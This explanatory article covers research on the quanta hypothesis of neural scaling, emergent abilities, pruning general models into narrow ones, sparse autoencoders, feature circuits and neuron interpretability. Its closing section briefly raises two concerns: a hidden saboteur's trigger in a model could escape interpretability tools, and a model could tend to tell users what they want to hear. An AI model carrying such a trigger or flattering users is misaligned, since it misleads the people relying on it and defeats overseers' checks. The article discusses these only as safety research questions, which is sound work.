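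GPT-3 models behaved this way on arithmetic. Their accuracy at adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones seemed to jump with size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. More test questions showed that even the smaller models scored above chance. Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there. These were exact string match, which the five-token example illustrates, and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the correct option receives the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

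In a January 2026 essay, Michaud responds with multiple-choice tasks, which a model can answer with a single token, so there are no probabilities to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues explain such cases differently, saying that a tiny change in probability can flip the grade from 0 to 1. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had improved suddenly by this grade, they improved smoothly by the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves. For a whole benchmark to jump, though, the grades on many questions would have to flip at about the same model size, which would be natural if the questions all depended on one skill, such as matching an answer to its letter.

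The argument about metrics weakens the benchmark evidence more than it weakens the quantization model. The model describes jumps in loss, which is a continuous measure, so the drops on sparse parity are not an artefact of scoring. The model also predicts smooth average improvement on a task that draws on quanta of widely different frequencies. Performance should improve suddenly only if the task needs one quantum, or several that a network learns at about the same scale. Without an independent estimate of the frequencies, however, the theory is compatible with both gradual and sudden improvement.

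Repeating training with different random seeds could provide a better test. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps, but that others persist as bimodal distributions across seeds, with some runs doing well, others badly, and few in between. Averaging over seeds can therefore mislead. If half the runs have learned a skill, the average makes it look half-learned, even though no single model has half-learned it.

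Michaud now prefers what he calls a "weak quanta hypothesis", which claims less than the 2023 version. That version assumed that everything a network learns is discrete, but neither the token curves nor the clusters establish this.

### Skills that build on other skills

The 2023 theory also treated quanta as independent. The paper listed this among its limitations and suggested that a hierarchy might be more realistic. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark built such a hierarchy by changing multitask sparse parity so that several control bits can be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the task bits that the active problems use.

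The main experiment used four simple problems of 4 bits each, drawn from 64 task bits, and one composite problem that combined all 16 of their bits. When the training data contained the simple problems and the composite in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of the 40 learned it, although they saw at least as many composite examples.

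There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64 but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, which gives a sense of how much harder the composite is to learn directly. A network that already computes the four small parities only has to combine four values. Depth helps because one layer can compute the small parities and the next can combine them. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite much faster than networks with one, even when the researchers widened the shallow networks to match their parameter count.

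So a network may need broad training to acquire a narrow skill, which could partly explain why general models do so well in specialist fields. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, do not need training on a broad collection of text.

### The order of learning in language models

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of ordering in real training runs. The group, led by Emmy Liu at Carnegie Mellon, proposed the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills appear in a stable order that is similar across models, and that composite skills appear after their components. They wrote 91 small tasks and used them to test saved checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One task is to turn "run"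 into "running", another is to put a word in capitals, and a composite task is to do both and produce "RUNNING".

Different models reached 80% accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. They learned copying early, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally the harder composite tasks. In 54 of 76 cases, a model learned the composite task no earlier than either of its two components. In 19 cases it learned the composite before one component, and in three before both.

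This is good evidence that the order is not arbitrary, but we can learn little from it about whether the skills are discrete. The argument about metrics applies here too. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 64% of the time. It would therefore reach 80% on the combined task later than on either step, even if every skill improved smoothly. Agreement between models also fell substantially when Liu and colleagues defined emergence relative to each model's own best score.

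*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends Michaud's theory in a way that may explain the exceptions. In this version, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the quantum is used and κ is how difficult it is given what the network has already learned. For example, x^8 is easier to learn once a network has learned to square a number, because squaring x three times gives x^8.

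They tested this on another variant of sparse parity, in which "child" problems build on "parent" problems. When the child problems were only slightly more common than the parents, networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct shortcut. The order therefore depends on the data as well as on the logical structure of the tasks. In another experiment, the loss on a two-part problem dropped to a plateau when the network learned one part and dropped again when it learned the other. The loss on a polygenic token should follow the same pattern, but in this experiment the researchers knew the parts in advance.

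### Why larger models learn rarer skills

The original theory gives each quantum a fixed share of the parameters, so a larger network has room for more quanta. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found that memory between examples also matters. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, written in randomly chosen tokens. They varied the rate from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

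Models learned the comparison task in order of frequency relative to similar tasks already in the text, as Michaud's theory predicts. Only larger models learned the rare versions. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough showed grokking.

Small models seemed to learn a little from each rare example and then lose it as they trained on other text. In one test, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples constant but grouped them in bunches up to 100 batches apart. Wider gaps led to a higher loss on the task. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that only the number of examples matters, at least when a model sees each example once.

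The gradients may explain why larger models remember better. Updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the rare task in a model with 20 million parameters, but the overlap was close to zero in a model with 1 billion. In the paper's mathematical model, a task consists of many features, and a network keeps those with the highest product of frequency and usefulness. This keeps Michaud's idea of a ranked list but allows a small network to learn part of a task. The experiments did not cover the largest models or very long training runs, and the researchers present interference as one cause among several.

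### Making a general model narrow

Narrow systems may be cheaper to run, easier to check and less likely to have dangerous abilities. If learning a narrow skill requires broad training, developers of narrow systems must remove the unwanted skills afterwards. The simplest approach is pruning, which deletes neurons or other components that contribute little to the desired task.

Michaud and colleagues tried to remove one skill and keep another in small networks that had learned two separate composite parity problems. They deleted the neurons that mattered least for the problem they wanted to keep, and accuracy on that problem soon fell. Brief retraining restored it, but could often recover some ability on the other problem too, because the two shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied between random seeds. The separation was cleaner when the researchers first trained the network on the problem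 to be kept, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. After that, retraining could not bring back the other problem at any level of pruning. Anyone who prunes a model to remove a dangerous ability should therefore check whether retraining restores it.

The paper then compared pruning with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the narrow task was to recognize even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network generally needed less data for a given final size than distillation or training from scratch. Only aggressive pruning could reliably reach the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

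For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. A pruned and retrained Llama-3.2-1B reached a given loss with far less data than a model of similar size trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. Pruning has an advantage in this comparison, however, because the pruned model keeps weights from its original training, while the distilled one starts from random weights. The comparison is most relevant to a developer who already has a suitable general model.

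Pruning components by estimated importance gave a lower loss at first than deleting them at random, but random pruning caught up after moderate retraining. In one comparison, both versions returned to about the original model's loss of 1.3 nats at the same point in retraining. This suggests that Llama has no distinct set of "Python neurons", although the importance estimates were less reliable for some components than others. Their correlation with the measured effect of deletion was 0.80 for single neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, the shared channel through which layers pass information.

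Michaud and colleagues did not measure what the pruned Llama models could still do outside Python, so the result is about efficiency, and safety remains untested. They link the longer-term prospects for narrow systems to what makes general models capable. If a model's abilities come from many task-specific circuits, a developer could in principle transfer the relevant ones to a smaller network, but if they come mainly from a single general algorithm, it may be hard to build a narrow system that performs as well as a general one.

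## Features, circuits and the limits of interpretability in larger models

The pruning experiments on Llama found no distinct set of "Python neurons", so neurons may be the wrong parts to look for. Many interpretability researchers had reached that view years earlier. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they later found them in language models too.

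The usual explanation is superposition. A layer with d neurons has only d perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. By giving each feature (a property of the input) one of these directions, a model can represent more features than the layer has neurons, as long as few are active at once.

Three features, A, B and C, can fit in two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activations with its direction, with negative results replaced by zero. If only A is active, at strength 1, the dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so B and C read zero. If A and B are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. This interference is tolerable if features rarely occur together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that if features are sparse enough, the number a layer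 can store in a form the next layer can easily read grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The result is about what is possible, and real models may store far fewer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + …

where each v_i is a direction from a large dictionary, f_i is its strength on this input, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the dictionary entries, or latents, so most of the f_i are zero on any one input. The hope is that each latent corresponds to one feature.

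### Circuits built from features

Michaud was the third of six authors on *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024), a project led by Samuel Marks to trace how such features work together. The team trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70m, with 64 times as many latents as activations.

They then estimated how much each feature affects a given output. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", the output can be measured by m, the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure a feature's effect exactly, one would run the model on the first prompt, set the feature to the value it has on the second, and record the change in m, which takes a separate run for every feature. A faster method is to multiply the gradient of m with respect to the feature by the change in the feature. If m rises by 0.3 per unit and the feature goes from 0 to 2, the estimated effect is 0.6.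 One gradient computation covers every feature. Because this straight-line estimate is too low in the earliest layers, the group used gradients from ten points between the two values.

Features whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold become the nodes of the circuit. A similar estimate for each connection determines which nodes to join. The SAEs missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and the circuits include this error as extra nodes.

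To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison favours features, however, because everything an SAE missed at a given point counts as a single error node. When the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance fell sharply.

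Circuits small enough for a person to understand also account for less of a model's performance. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", an 86-node circuit contained two understandable paths. One detected whether the main subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs, and the other carried this information to the end of the relative clause. But the circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

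The group also tested a practical use for circuits. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. Their method, SHIFT, finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions. A person then inspects the circuit's features and switches off those that look irrelevant to the task. The group judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table gives percentages on a balanced test set, where a gender score of 50 means the classifier's answers carry no information about gender.

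| Classifier | Predicts profession | Predicts gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons most responsible for the gender signal removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the original biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT beat the neuron method, even though the neuron method used the balanced data to choose what to remove. The retrained version almost matched a classifier that never had the problem. But the researchers had introduced the gender cue themselves, so the experiment does not test whether people would recognize a cue they weren't expecting.

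Marks and colleagues built circuits for thousands of token clusters that they found with variants of Michaud's quanta discovery method. One cluster contained tokens that continue a sequence. Its circuit combined general features for "the next item" with narrow ones that detect an earlier pattern such as "A3" and help predict "4" after the next "A". A cluster that looks like a single skill can therefore contain several mechanisms, which is another reason not to treat each cluster as one quantum.

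Michaud led a more ambitious attempt to fully reverse-engineer much smaller networks. The method, MIPS (2024), trains a recurrent network on an algorithmic task, simplifies the network, and turns the learned algorithm into Python code. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve.

### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but grokking networks represent numbers on circles, which take two dimensions. Joshua Engels, then at MIT, led a search for similar structures in language models, published as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). The team first had to define when a feature needs several dimensions.

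They call a feature reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be roughly independent. A set of dog breeds, each with its own direction, is reducible because only one breed is active at a time. The days of the week on a circle fail both conditions. They fail the first because a day's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position however the circle is rotated, and the second because no line through the circle passes close to more than a few days.

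Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each candidate came. They grouped SAE latents that point in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the results in two dimensions. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. All three formed circles in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

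To test whether models use the circles, the group gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the model's internal representation of "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector at that token with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the model towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. When they tried positions throughout the circle's plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

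The circles are therefore part of the computation, at least in these tasks. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions correctly. The search found few other interpretable examples, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them.

Anthropic published a more detailed example in October 2025. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, archival version 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, a skill Michaud had found in one of his Pythia clusters. The model must track how many characters are on the current line, compare that count with the line width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

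The model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Neighbouring counts would be too hard to tell apart on a straight line, and giving each count its own dimension would use too many dimensions. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that the two align when the end of the line is near. Replacing the average activation for one count with that for another changed where the model broke the line.

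Ten SAE-like features cover the same curve, each responding to a range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues regard the curve and the ten features as two valid descriptions, but note that using separate features splits one simple object into many pieces. The curve is the simpler description here, but it is hard to find when researchers do not already know which quantity to look for.

Michaud also co-wrote *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), which examined how SAE features are arranged relative to one another. It found parallelograms such as man–woman–king–queen, which became clearer once distracting directions such as word length were removed. It also found a region where features for mathematics and code cluster together.

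### When a larger dictionary finds few new features

Curved features could keep larger SAEs from learning rare features. On a circle, for example, an SAE can lower its loss slightly by adding more latents, each covering a shorter arc, which leaves fewer latents for rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, adapted Brill's theory of neural scaling to work out when this would happen.

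They assume that the i-th most common feature appears with frequency p_i proportional to i^−(1+α), as with quanta, and that n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β. If every feature were a single direction, each would need one latent, and an SAE with N latents would find the N most common features. With manifolds, the best allocation makes one more latent equally useful everywhere, which gives

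n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If α < β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β < α, the most common features take a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature alone takes about a third of the latents, and finding ten times as many features requires about 27 times as many latents. Even when only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features in a simulation.

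Nobody knows which case applies to real SAEs. If α matches the parameter exponents of language models, it lies between about 0.07 and 0.34. The team also tried to estimate α from how often latents are active in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs, and got 0.5 to 0.7. But they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and under their formula the slope equals −(1+α), which would make α negative.

To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, which would put SAEs in the bad case. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Real features vary in this way. The circle for days, for instance, is closer to a cone because its radius changes with how strongly the feature is active. They consider this the strongest argument that real SAEs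 avoid the bad case.

Other evidence also suggests, though weakly, that SAEs do not use thousands of latents to cover one manifold. If they did, many latents would point in almost the same direction, and few in Gemma Scope do. Only ten features from a dictionary of 10 million covered the line-length curve in Haiku. In SAEs trained on InceptionV1, many latents did point in almost the same direction as another latent, but these could be duplicates. Michaud and his co-authors are also unsure how SAEs treat curves that ripple through many dimensions.

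Large dictionaries require a lot of compute. Switch SAEs, from a 2024 paper that Michaud co-authored, reduce this by sending each activation vector to one of several smaller SAEs. They reconstruct activations better for the same training compute, but some of the smaller SAEs learn the same features.

### Do neurons need untangling at all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was largely a misreading. Cammarata works at Goodfire, where Michaud did the SAE study, and had helped find the circuit that first seemed to demonstrate superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons. He now argues that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, so the network was not storing a car feature there.

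Cammarata blames InceptionV1's confusing late layers on its architecture. In a version with ordinary improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He thinks many apparent mixtures develop from a single starting point. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are no longer next to each other. The 90% estimate is preliminary, and he acknowledges that it depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

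Critics found the essay's conclusion too sweeping. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture.

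Research published in November supports a narrower version of the claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these represent related concepts. This could help explain why Llama had no separate Python neurons, since a skill can depend on many neurons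 that are each understandable.

The newer work also weakens the comparison between features and neurons in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that neurons can form sparse circuits too. One likely reason for the difference is that Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of the activations as a neuron, whereas the recent studies concern the hidden units of MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

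Cammarata's argument weakens the work on circles and curves less, because these lie in the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in that stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need SAEs or geometric methods for the information that passes between layers.

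Readable neurons would not make a large model easy to understand, either. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models (models that use all their neurons on every token), though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

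### Interpretability and safety at scale

The rising count fits a concern that Michaud draws from the quanta hypothesis. If larger models improve by learning ever rarer skills, they contain more mechanisms, and the tools for finding them must grow too. A method that finds common mechanisms first may miss a rare but dangerous one. Michaud hopes that the mechanisms relevant to safety are common. This is plausible for a general tendency, such as telling users what they want to hear, which would operate in many conversations. It is less plausible for a saboteur's trigger, which might appear in only a handful of prompts and never in the text used to train an SAE.

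Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Joshua Engels and their colleagues say they now choose problems that bear directly on safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on tasks with checkable results. Earlier that year, the team had found that SAEs were worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. SHIFT would give them the kind of measurable result they want, but Marks and colleagues demonstrated it on a model with only 70 million parameters.

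The disagreement is partly about timing. If dangerous systems arrive before a full decomposition is possible, the pragmatic approach is the safer choice. But a team that works only on known problems is less likely to discover a mechanism nobody suspected. In a January 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Michaud and his many coauthors called for both better ways to take networks apart and clearer practical goals.

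Michaud's interest in interpretability also goes beyond safety. He has suggested that taking networks apart may reveal some of the parts that make up human thought. With Simon and colleagues, he has argued that deep learning will have a scientific theory. Such a theory could explain regularities like scaling laws without listing every mechanism, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. But a developer could not tell from the theory alone whether a particular model contains a dangerous mechanism.
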